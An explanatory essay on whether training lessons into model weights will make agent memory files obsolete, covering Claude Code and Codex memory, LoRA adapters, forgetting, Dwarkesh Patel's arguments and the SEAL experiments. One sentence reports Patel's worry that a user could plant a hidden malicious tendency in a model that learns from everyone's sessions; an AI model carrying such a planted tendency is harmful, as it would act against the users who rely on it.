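# Will continual learning in weights make agent memory files obsolete?

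## Memory files, weight updates and what "obsolete" would mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it runs a command or opens a page, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) lists reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use as the abilities that typically distinguish an agent from a language model alone. Developers have already trained much of the reasoning and tool use into the model itself, but memory has mostly stayed outside it. An agent carries what it learns from one session to the next as text, in notes and instruction files that the model rereads. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin et al., 2026) describes the memory of agents in production as almost exclusively text.

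Some researchers regard those files as a stopgap and want agents to train their lessons into the model instead. Morris (2025), for example, titled a talk *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that an agent learning on the fly would need to update its model so often that the cost and delay rule the method out. Comparing what each method does with the same lesson helps in judging between them.

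### Weights, context and files

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training sets. They normally stay fixed once the model is in use, and a weight update is any change that further training makes to them. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. Text in the window can change what the model does without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three invoices in a house format will write the fourth in that format, but the effect disappears when the window is cleared. While it runs, the model also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. People can hardly read this cache, and other models cannot use it.

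A memory file is a text document, stored outside the model, that an agent writes or receives and then reads in a later session. It works through in-context learning, but it persists after the context window ends. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies memory by where it persists, so a note from a database still counts as external memory after the agent pastes it into the prompt.

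"Continual learning" means improving from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities. Older research focused on learning in the model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can also learn continually through an external store, without changing the model. The term is therefore ambiguous unless it is qualified with "in weights" or "in text".

### One lesson, kept as text

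Suppose a firm uses a coding agent on its billing system. On Monday the agent runs the deployment script and the release fails. An engineer tells it that billing deployments need the flag `--drain-first`. During the week the team's reviewers reject four of its changes. One mixed a bug fix with cleanup of nearby code, one added a helper function that the team already had, and two went against conventions that the reviewers follow but nobody had written down.

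By Friday the agent has encountered a fact, the flag, and a habit. It can record the flag in one line of its memory file, but it can record only part of the habit because some of it is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully write down.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the lesson could go in two kinds of file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions and rules, and the agent writes "auto memory", which holds what it has learned. Anthropic advises people to add to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something it should have known. The agent saves corrections from the user and skips whatever it could work out from the code. Here the agent saves the engineer's remark about the flag in auto memory, and someone on the team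 adds two of the reviewers' objections to CLAUDE.md.

For each code repository, Claude Code stores the agent's notes in an ordinary folder on the developer's machine, with an index called MEMORY.md and a separate file for each topic. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The agent opens topic files only when it needs them. So next Monday the agent starts with an empty context window, receives the index, sees a line about billing deployments, opens the note and types the flag.

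OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead waits until a conversation has gone idle and then turns it into memory files in the background, according to its *Memories* documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI also tells teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that several coding agents can read. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, compares such files to onboarding documents that the agent gets again each session.

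Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations. Slightly simplified:

action = π_θ(input, R(M, input), goal)

new M = U(M, input, action, feedback)

M is the memory, R reads from it and U writes to it. π_θ is the model with weights θ. The second equation updates M at every step, but neither equation changes θ. In Du's account, U should merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete entries as well as append them. If a user corrects the date format on three separate days, a good U replaces the three episodes with one stated preference. Consolidation means reworking raw experience into a more compact and reliable form, usually offline. Developers can do it in text or in weights.

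A model may not follow a note in its context window. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats memory files as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and that longer files reduce adherence. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a bug that happened five times even though the agent saved a note after each failure. This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an agent can store a lesson and still fail to act on it. The usual way to measure how much memory helps is to run the same agent once with its memory kept between tasks and once with the memory wiped. The gain is the first score minus the second, and it can be zero even if all the notes are correct.

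### The same lesson, trained into weights

Weight updates can start from the same material as a text memory. In Fang and colleagues' system, a language model reads each session and writes each main point as a dated sentence. A text memory would store those sentences, but this system turns them into training examples, because training on the raw sentences or on the dialogue itself carried over poorly to answering questions.

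For each point, the system writes several types of question, each with a target answer. For the billing flag, paraphrases would ask in different words which flag the deployment needs. A counterfactual would claim that the deployment needs no flag, and the target answer would correct that claim. An "unknown" would ask about something the session never covered, such as the flag for the mobile app, and the target answer would be a refusal. Without such refusals in the training set, the model stops declining questions it can't answer.

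Fang and colleagues worked on facts about users. To teach a model the reviewers' habit, a developer would more naturally pair each task with the code the reviewers finally accepted. The examples show the habit, so nobody has to put it into words, which is a large part of the appeal of weights for tacit knowledge. It is unclear whether four rejected changes are enough to teach the habit.

Training then needs a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a language model this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of the wanted answer, added up over the words. If the model gives `--drain-first` a probability of 0.02, the loss on that word is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. One gradient step moves each weight the other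 way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. The training program updates all the trainable weights this way at once, then repeats with the next examples. Practical optimisers follow the same principle but adjust the step size for each weight.

The developers then test the changed model and load it onto their servers in place of the old one. On Monday the agent starts with an empty context window and no note, but if the training worked, it still types the flag. According to Fang and colleagues, the compute needed to answer a question no longer grows with the length of the history, but every write to memory now requires a training run.

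Storing memory in weights also reduces legibility, the degree to which a person can read what an agent has learned and trace where it came from. The engineer can open the note and correct a typo in the flag, but she cannot find the flag in the weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates text and other external stores strongest on provenance and deletion, and memory inside the model weakest. Rollback, returning a system to an earlier state after a bad change, is also coarser with weights, because going back to last month's saved model throws out everything the model has learned since, good or bad.

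### Adapters and forgetting

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power and memory. The usual shortcut is to leave them unchanged and train a small set of added weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the version most people now use, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in *LoRA*. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) calls it a common technique for fine-tuning large models.

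Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of d_in numbers x and gives out a list of d_out numbers, Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and r is small. The matrix the model uses becomes

W + BA

so the output is Wx + BAx. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original was, and gradient steps then change only A and B. For each matrix this means r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers in place of d_in × d_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 and r = 8 as typical sizes. For a square matrix that comes to 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million, or 1 in 256.

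The trained A and B matrices are called an adapter, and the unchanged model is called the base model. An operator can add BA to W once and run the result at the original speed, or keep adapters separate and swap them. Either way, the change to W can have a rank of at most r. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, and on GPT-3 they found that an r of one or two could be enough. They tested tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, so their result doesn't show whether a low-rank change could store years of a firm's facts.

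Any weight update can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge or skills as it trains on something new. This happens because the weights that help produce the flag also help produce many other outputs. The training loss in the example counts only errors about the billing system, so an update that makes the model better at producing the flag lowers the loss even if it damages the model's French. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites declines in domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension after repeated training, and the size of such declines varies greatly with the method.

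An adapter limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. The base model stays intact, so removing the adapter restores the old behaviour. While attached, however, the adapter adds BAx to the output for every input, including inputs unrelated to billing. An adapter can also lose what it has learned. In Fang and colleagues' setting, training on a later session could overwrite an earlier fact. Text stores avoid this kind of interference but can fail in another way, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. The old note is still on disk, but newer notes outrank it in the search, so the agent never sees it.

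### Whose weights change

People who argue about "learning in the weights" often have different designs in mind, and evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

A shared update changes the model that every user receives. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic collecting successful Claude Code sessions and training a new model on them each month, but says this would not be continual learning. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a more ambitious method from Google researchers, in which the model moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights during a scheduled offline phase. The method is still research, but in a model that serves everybody, it would amount to a shared update.

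A shared update is a poor place to keep either of the billing team's lessons. The flag is useless to other customers, and the firm may well not want them to have it. Reviewers at another firm may prefer the reverse of the habit. More general lessons do carry over, such as looking for a deployment guide before running the script. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar distinction between information, which notes and documentation supply now, and gains in intelligence, which arrive with the next generation of models.

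A per-customer update serves one person or organisation, usually through an adapter on a shared base model. Such an update could store both the flag and the habit. Fang and colleagues train one adapter for each user. According to *Memory and Continual Learning*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the startup Engram wants to put a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows the company as an employee of several years would. Sequoia gives no test results for this.

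The remaining design gives each agent a full copy of the model, with every weight free to change. Two agents at the same firm would come to differ, as two colleagues do. This is perhaps the closest match to an agent that learns on the job like a person, but it needs by far the most storage. Hu and colleagues put 100 full copies of GPT-3 at about 35 terabytes, against 354 gigabytes for one base model with 100 adapters. The storage needed for full copies is therefore not an argument against adapters. Likewise, if a shared update succeeds, we learn little about whether a firm can do without its own notes.

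### What would count as "obsolete"

The claim that learning in weights will make memory files obsolete has three versions, ranging from fairly mild to bold, and the later sections test each one.

The strongest version of the claim is that agents will have no text store at all. Notes, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md would all disappear, so a team leader who changed a rule would have to get the change into the weights. An update to a shared model could not do this alone, because one team's rule does not belong in everyone else's model. Some research designs move in this direction. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that writes experience into LoRA weights while it is still working on a task, with explicit text memory optional.

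In a more moderate version, the firm keeps the text but the agent never consults it. The firm stores session logs and dated notes so that people can find out what the agent learned and from whom, and so that developers can train a replacement. The firm could test whether the agent depends on these files by deleting the folder overnight. If the agent works just as well on Tuesday as it did on Monday, it wasn't using the text, though the firm has lost its audit trail and perhaps its training data.

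In the mildest version of obsolescence, the agent still reads text, but for fewer things. The reviewers' habit moves into the weights, and the flag stays in a file, where the engineer can change it in ten seconds. Most of the hybrid systems in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* work this way, with stable skills in the weights and an external store as the durable record that people can audit. Fang and colleagues' own system does too, although they describe the text store as a means of auditing the weights. The adapter answers first, and a small classifier checks the answer against stored text. If the text does not support the answer, the base model answers again from the retrieved notes. Because this check runs on every question, deleting the folder would make answers worse immediately. The effect would be greatest for facts that have recently changed and facts the agent was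 never told, since the adapter tends to make up an answer when it has none.

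## The argument that agents must learn in their weights, and the replies

The best-known case for training an agent's lessons into its weights relies on reasoning and personal experience more than on measurement. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of interviews with AI researchers, made it in June 2025 in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and he has extended it several times since. He doesn't number his steps, but across the essays he makes four claims:

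1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve on the job, and models don't.
2. Written instructions can't carry the tacit knowledge that a job teaches.
3. Context can't grow without limit, and compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise.
4. Real use produces the most valuable training data, and AI companies throw it away.

In August 2026 he concluded in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people "if they're forced to just write Markdown files from session to session". Markdown is the plain-text format of memory files such as CLAUDE.md.

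In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also describes the opposing view, which he thinks the large AI companies are betting on. These companies use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If they do this on millions of tasks with checkable answers, the model may become so good at learning within a session that "we don't need to distill back to weights to get on-the-job learning". Distilling here means training a model to do without some text what it used to do with that text in its context. Employers often say that a new hire isn't net productive for six months, but perhaps those six months of learning could fit into the context window. Someone who holds this view can agree with Patel that agents must learn and still see no need to change their weights.

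### 1. People improve on the job and models don't

Patel's evidence comes from his own attempts to use language models for work. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than 100 hours building small tools for his podcast to tidy automatic transcripts, find clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks that start and end with text, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The models also never got better at them. His human editors had noticed many small things for themselves and thought about what the audience responds to, while with a model he could only keep changing the prompt. He kept paying a person to rewrite the transcripts.

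One example in the essay complicates the claim. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He then rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, and its suggestions were good from then on. The model improved during the session but lost the improvement when the session ended. A memory file might carry that lesson into later sessions.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies by asking why Patel doesn't collect examples of such corrections and put them into the context from the start. He also reprints a comment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve the podcast tasks, and that the only obstacle is that nobody offers this as an easy feature. Mowshowitz would store Patel's taste in text and Greenblatt would store it in weights, but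 neither reports having tried his approach.

Greenblatt also doubts that learning is the main thing missing. He wrote in 2025 that, on most useful tasks, models fail because they are bad agents or get confused. He was judging the models of the time, and his objection has probably weakened since. As agents get better at long tasks, they are more likely to be limited by their inability to learn the particulars of a workplace.

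Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied with the example of coding in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei responded that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new engineer needs six months to pick up, then the model has learned the job in its context window.

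Amodei shows that a model can do without slow learning where a workplace's knowledge is written down. Patel's video editors, however, rely on months of conversation and half-noticed reactions. Amodei answered that a future model would look through old interviews, past edits and online comments, and ask the staff questions. This may work, but only if those sources contain what the editors learned. Amodei's evidence about complaints is also weak. Patel reminded him of a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools in repositories they knew well, while their measured productivity fell by about 20%. The study predates current models, but it gives a reason to distrust users' impressions, whether favorable or unfavorable.

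In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that a company can't practically avoid the problem by teaching every skill before release, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for each small judgement a job requires. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel's answer is that labs prepare their slides differently, and that each job contains a hundred such judgements that change from day to day.

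As Patel paraphrased him to Amodei, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a different claim, which is that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn Excel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Both criticisms are about how much a model learns from an experience, and they would apply equally whether the model wrote everything down or changed its weights every night.

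Amodei answered the Sutton objection by saying that the practice environments aren't meant to cover every skill. He recalled that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow body of text, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to do things it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house prices. He expects RL to generalise better too as the training tasks broaden. If he is right, models will need less coaching in common tools, but they still can't learn from broad training how a particular lab prepares its slides.

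The first step of the argument is therefore mostly right. Agents need some way to learn what is particular to a workplace, more in some jobs than in others. Patel's evidence for this is his own experience with tools he built, which shows that the lessons have to last beyond the session but not where they have to be stored.

### 2. Written instructions can't carry tacit knowledge

Patel argues that agents must learn in their weights by comparing them to pupils learning the saxophone. In his June 2025 version, a pupil tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher refines the instructions for the pupil after him. In the August 2026 version, the pupils write the notes themselves, and there are infinitely many pupils.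 Patel argued that no sequence of notes would let any of them play proficiently at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

This argument is convincing for saxophones but applies less well to agents, because everyone in the queue is a beginner. A coding agent joins the billing team already trained on an enormous amount of code, so it is closer to a professional saxophonist joining a new band. She can get a great deal from a score marked with where to slow down and where to leave room for the singer. How much notes can help an agent depends on the gap between what the job demands and what the agent can already do.

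Mowshowitz disputes even the beginner's case. He points out that a model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of notes and use tools and small programs, and that the teacher can send in the same pupil in the same state of mind as often as she likes. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, though he grants that a language model couldn't do it alone. This probably refutes Patel's "no sequence of text" claim if code counts as text. But his method would replace practice with an engineering project, and a firm is unlikely to start one to capture the taste of a few code reviewers.

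Examples seem a better answer. The billing team could train its reviewers' habit into the weights from pairs of tasks and accepted code, but it could also save those pairs in a file for the agent to read before it starts. Patel's essay-writing sessions are evidence that this can work. He never put his style into rules, but when he showed the model a rewritten paragraph, it picked up enough to be useful.

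Patel expects trouble at the next stage, when someone has to condense all this into a summary. Claude Code shortens a long session by replacing it with a summary, which is called compaction. Patel reports that afterwards it would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz says he has had the same problem. But the lost lesson wasn't tacit, because someone could have stated the reason in a sentence. Mowshowitz suggests putting it in a code comment next to the optimisation, where the model would see it before removing anything, though he doesn't know whether this works yet. The episode does show that an automatic summary can discard what matters, which is a reason to keep the original examples as well.

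Tacit knowledge is also hard to get into weights. Patel himself estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people, so they need vastly more examples to learn the same thing. He also stresses that in most jobs the data is sparse and nobody can replay it. A campaign team, for example, cannot rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it. Present-day weight training does worst on sparse experience, while in-context learning does comparatively well: a model picked up Patel's style in context from a paragraph or so. His argument therefore depends on a new kind of weight update that learns from a handful of events. He wrote in 2025 that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into the models of the day.

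Greenblatt is less troubled by it. He suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that their brains do something like an RL update. He says AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each update. Both weaknesses are measurable and improving, so he thinks the difference is one of degree, not of kind as Patel believes. This is a fair reply to the claim that weight training could never resemble human learning, but AI still learns less efficiently for now.

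Patel's case is stronger for skills that need new concepts. Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model learned neither concept in training. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, and its weights don't change from one word to the next. A human student who worked through the books for a month would read the first page differently by the end. But the model can write explanations for itself and build on them, so the fixed number of layers limits each step, not the whole train of thought. Nobody seems to have run the experiment, and informed people disagree about how it would end.

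The second claim therefore fails as a general rule. Text can convey tacit knowledge through examples if the model is already close to being able to do the job. The claim may still hold for lists of rules, which many instruction files contain, and for skills far from anything in the training data. The saxophone story doesn't show how often real workplaces require such skills, which is an empirical question.

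### 3. Context runs out, and compression helps

In his 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel calls learning only in context unscalable, because the agent has to carry a key-value cache that grows with everything it learns. He adds that people's heads don't keep growing as they accumulate memories. People also compress what they learn, and he thinks the compression itself helps them generalise. He compares a model's exact recall of its context to that of some people with savant abilities, who can recall tables of random numbers years later.

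Amodei thinks the context window can get longer. He told Patel that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) would take a person days or weeks to read. He said that this much context, together with the broad skills from training, "may just be enough", though he didn't claim to know. He considers lengthening the window an engineering problem, which involves training on longer texts and storing the cache while the model runs.

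Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed roughly that size since, and that users report worse answers when the context gets very long. He was too pessimistic about length, since Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* gives the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old Google model, as roughly 2 million tokens. But even advocates of storing what agents learn as text agree with him that long contexts reduce quality. The memory-software company Letta, in its post *Continual Learning in Token Space*, says that frontier models are limited to 200,000 to 1 million tokens and that their reasoning degrades even within that limit.

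Amodei explained that answers can get worse when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. Patel later cited this remark and asked why skill at office tasks should carry over to building a company from scratch if skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long contexts. He admitted that he might be overreading the remark, and he probably was, since Amodei had described a mismatch that training on longer contexts could remove.

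The dispute about window length matters less for memory files than it seems, because the agent doesn't have to hold all its files in the window. Suppose it reserves half of a million-token window for the task at hand and uses the rest for notes that it must always see. If it adds 2,000 tokens of notes every working day, the space lasts 250 working days, or about a year. It can keep everything else on disk and open it when a task calls for it, as Claude Code does with its topic files. Patel's growing lump is a good objection to an agent that never clears its context. He would need a different argument against an agent with an index and a folder, either that it can't find the right note in time, which does happen, or that rereading costs too much.

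Finite space does force an agent to compress, but it can compress in text. Letta accepts that merely appending experience to a log is a poor substitute for learning, and that the usual practice of summarizing when the context window is full loses important details without warning. It proposes "sleep-time compute", in which a background process runs between sessions, looks for contradictions in the notes, draws general patterns out of single episodes and rewrites the memory accordingly. The consolidated notes can be as compact as the process manages to make them.

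Patel's claim that weights compress better has some support from pretraining, which compresses an immense amount of text into a network of fixed size that can then handle cases it never saw. But Amodei's history of GPT-1 and GPT-2 suggests that this depends on broad data, since GPT-1 was trained on narrower data and generalised much less than GPT-2. One firm's session logs are very narrow, so training on them could yield a model that memorises the firm's habits without generalising from them. The comparison isn't exact, because today's adapter starts from a broadly trained model, while GPT-1 started from random numbers. Still, Patel can't assume from the success of pretraining that small updates will work as well.

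*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, supports Patel's account of the problem but is more cautious about the solution. According to the essay, scale and pretraining have already greatly reduced catastrophic forgetting, and the main weakness is now transfer, the way one lesson makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models often learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later contexts. The essay lists written notes, retrieved documents and distillation into weights as partial remedies. A model's context window can hold only a limited number of notes, and a developer can't distil every context into the weights.

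Researchers had begun building on this part of the argument before Patel wrote about it. In December 2024, Google Research published Titans, a design that adds a small memory module to the main model. According to Transformer, the module changes its own weights during use whenever something surprising happens, while the main model's weights stay fixed. A later Google design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, a model built on this design, beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it has only 0.76 to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, told an investor that he doubted it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

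Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, also expects someone to find a better method. Transformer quotes him as expecting a major change in the algorithms behind language models, with continual learning perhaps three to five big papers away. This view is compatible with thinking that present methods are inadequate.

The limited size of the context window doesn't rule out files, because they can grow outside the window and an agent can condense them. It is plausible that learning in weights generalises better, which would be an advantage over files, but the argument for this so far rests mostly on analogies with human memory and pretraining.

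### 4. AI companies throw away the best training data

Patel's fourth claim is that AI companies waste the chance to improve their models through use. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to inference (running models for users), and says that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet only use exposes a model to real organisations and reveals what people want from it and which mistakes it tends to make. In his essay he compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship and gets ever more classroom exercises instead. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, the startup Trajectory similarly complains that trillions of tokens of agent interactions "get thrown away".

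This data seems likely to be valuable, although Patel does not measure how valuable. He expects its value to taper off. In the December 2025 essay, he supposes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their assignments and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see something important that all the others had missed.

Letta objects that someone has to decide what to learn from all this experience. Session logs don't label what is worth learning. If the billing team accepts a change, the reviewers may have liked it, or they may have been in a hurry. Letta notes that lightweight fine-tuning methods such as LoRA leave this question open, along with how to weigh new information against old and how to notice that an update has done harm. RL makes the problem worse because it typically reduces a whole attempt to a single score. If a reviewer rejects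 a change with the comment "we already have a helper for this," an agent can copy that reason into a note, but a score of zero leaves it out.

This is a strong objection to automatic weight updates but a weaker one to weight updates in general, because a company can turn a reviewer's sentence into training examples, much as Fang and colleagues did with facts from conversations. An agent that writes notes also has to choose what is worth keeping. Liu argues more broadly in Transformer that present methods depend on people to prepare the model's data, while a human-level learner would have to gather its own data and work out what problem it was facing.

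Deciding whose data to train on is just as difficult. Letta asks whether a company with millions of users should train a separate model for each one, or train shared weights on everyone's private experience and risk leaking one user's information to another. Patel himself worries that a user could plant a hidden malicious tendency in a model that learns from everyone. He also expects many firms to resist handing over their sessions, and AI companies to respond by offering discounts or withholding their best models from firms that refuse.

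A company that solves all this will have a better shared model, but that model still won't contain information about the billing team's flag. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested a division of labour to Patel that takes account of this. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Each agent would consist of what Karpathy has called a "cognitive core", plus the knowledge and skills for its own job. The suggestion doesn't require the job knowledge to be in weights.

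The step therefore supports the claim that AI companies should train on experience from real use, but it gives much less support to the claim that each agent must have its own changing weights. The agent's notes might well be among the most useful training data.

### From "agents must learn" to "agents must learn in weights"

Of the four claims, only the ones about tacit knowledge and compression bear directly on the place of storage, and those are the two with the least evidence behind them. Letta makes the gap easy to see with a little notation. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights θ and on the text in its context, c. For each task t, a loss L measures how badly it does. In a slightly simplified form, continual learning means keeping the total small over a long series of tasks:

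minimise L₁(θ₁, c₁) + L₂(θ₂, c₂) + … + L_T(θ_T, c_T)

For the billing flag, a developer can lower the loss by training θ, or the agent can lower it by adding a line to c. The formula gives no reason to prefer either change. Anyone who argues that the agent must learn in θ has to add a reason, such as that c will fill up, that some lessons can't be put into c, or that θ is cheaper in the long run.

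Updating a model's weights can raise the loss on earlier tasks, and so can a careless edit to its context. Letta replies that an old text file can be restored in a moment, while keeping a copy of a large model for every new fact is impractical. That overstates the problem for adapters, which are small enough to save regularly. In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) give a better reason for caution. They call learning in weights "promising, but delicate" because a trained network entangles its knowledge with its skills.

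Letta sells software for agent memory, so it has an interest in the answer. In June 2026 it nonetheless conceded that language models, though very good at using context, "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks", so the memory of a long-lived agent can degrade. Letta proposes using RL to train models to manage memory better. This training would put the skill of keeping notes into the weights, but the agent would still need the notes themselves, which would stay in text.

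The opposing replies are less exact. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible. Transformer quotes him as saying that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems", which he expects to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without extra work. He may be right, but his prediction gives Patel little to answer. Amodei's position is more moderate than people sometimes make it sound. He told Patel that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and might solve it soon, but the only method he then described was a longer context. He evidently uses the term to include methods that don't change the weights.

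The venture capital firm a16z grants in *Why We Need Continual Learning* that systems based on context work, and asks whether they are near their ceiling. That question is still largely open. To show that agents must learn in their weights, and not only that they must learn, one would have to show that text fails to capture important lessons, and that a weight update can teach those same lessons from the same small amount of experience without making the agent worse at other things. Patel's essays make the first claim plausible for some jobs. On the second, Patel mostly expresses confidence that researchers will find a way.

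### From learning in weights to the end of files

Even if Patel is entirely right, memory files would still be useful. He says that agents can't do whole jobs with nothing but Markdown files, but files could still help agents that also learn in their weights. An experienced saxophonist still brings sheet music because the programme changes from one evening to the next, and an employee with ten years at a firm still looks up the current price list.

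The conclusion that files will disappear also assumes that weights will do everything files now do, including jobs unrelated to skill. Weights would have to take in a rule change as soon as a team leader makes it, and let an engineer see and correct a wrong rule. None of Patel's four claims addresses this assumption, and his essays don't argue for it.

Patel's own prediction about competition gives firms a reason to keep their notes and session logs. Today a developer can start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once models improve by working with a firm, Patel expects that switching to a rival will be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one, and that AI companies will charge accordingly. A firm that has kept its notes and logs can give them to the new model on the first day, but it can't reuse an adapter trained for the old model, because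 an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with.

Letta predicts that developers will eventually distil text memories into weights, for efficiency and a closer fit to the user, and that each agent will outlast many models. When a new base model arrives, the developer would use the accumulated text to generate fresh training examples and distil the memories again. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes two possible ways forward. One is a similar sequence, in which a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later distils them. The other is to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, so that the system learns continuously over timescales from seconds to years, as animals do. It might then make little sense to ask whether a lesson is in a file or in the weights, but nobody has yet built such a system at scale.

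## Experiments that train new knowledge into a model

Patel expects researchers to find a weight update that works with little experience and preserves a model's other abilities. Several groups have tried to build one since 2025, using similar experiments. They quiz a model on new material, update its weights on that material, and repeat the quiz without the material in the context window. Most also run unrelated tests before and after the update to measure forgetting.

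### Letting the model write its own training data

Training a model on the plain text of a document teaches it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried it with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions. Before training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage. After training on the passage, it answered 33.5% correctly.

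Their method, SEAL, has the model rewrite the passage before it trains, much as a student turns a lecture into notes:

1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit.
2. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the share of correct answers becomes the score of the self-edit.
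4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the researchers keep the best one for each and train the model to write more like it.

Steps 3 and 4 are a simple kind of reinforcement learning that makes the model better at writing training data. What it learns about a single passage is stored in an adapter. Two rounds raised accuracy from 39.7%, with the model's original self-edits, to 47.0%. When GPT-4.1, a much larger model, wrote the implications, accuracy was 46.3%. Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on 200 passages in one run and tested it on all 974 questions. Accuracy was 41.0% with the original self-edits and 43.8% with the improved ones.

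A self-edit is a list of plain sentences, which an agent could have saved in a memory file instead. The improvement therefore came from better notes, though the model trained on them rather than rereading them. Accuracy also reached only 47%. Zweiger and colleagues picked SQuAD because the model fully understands the passages when they are in its context window, so this score means that training left much of each passage out of the weights.

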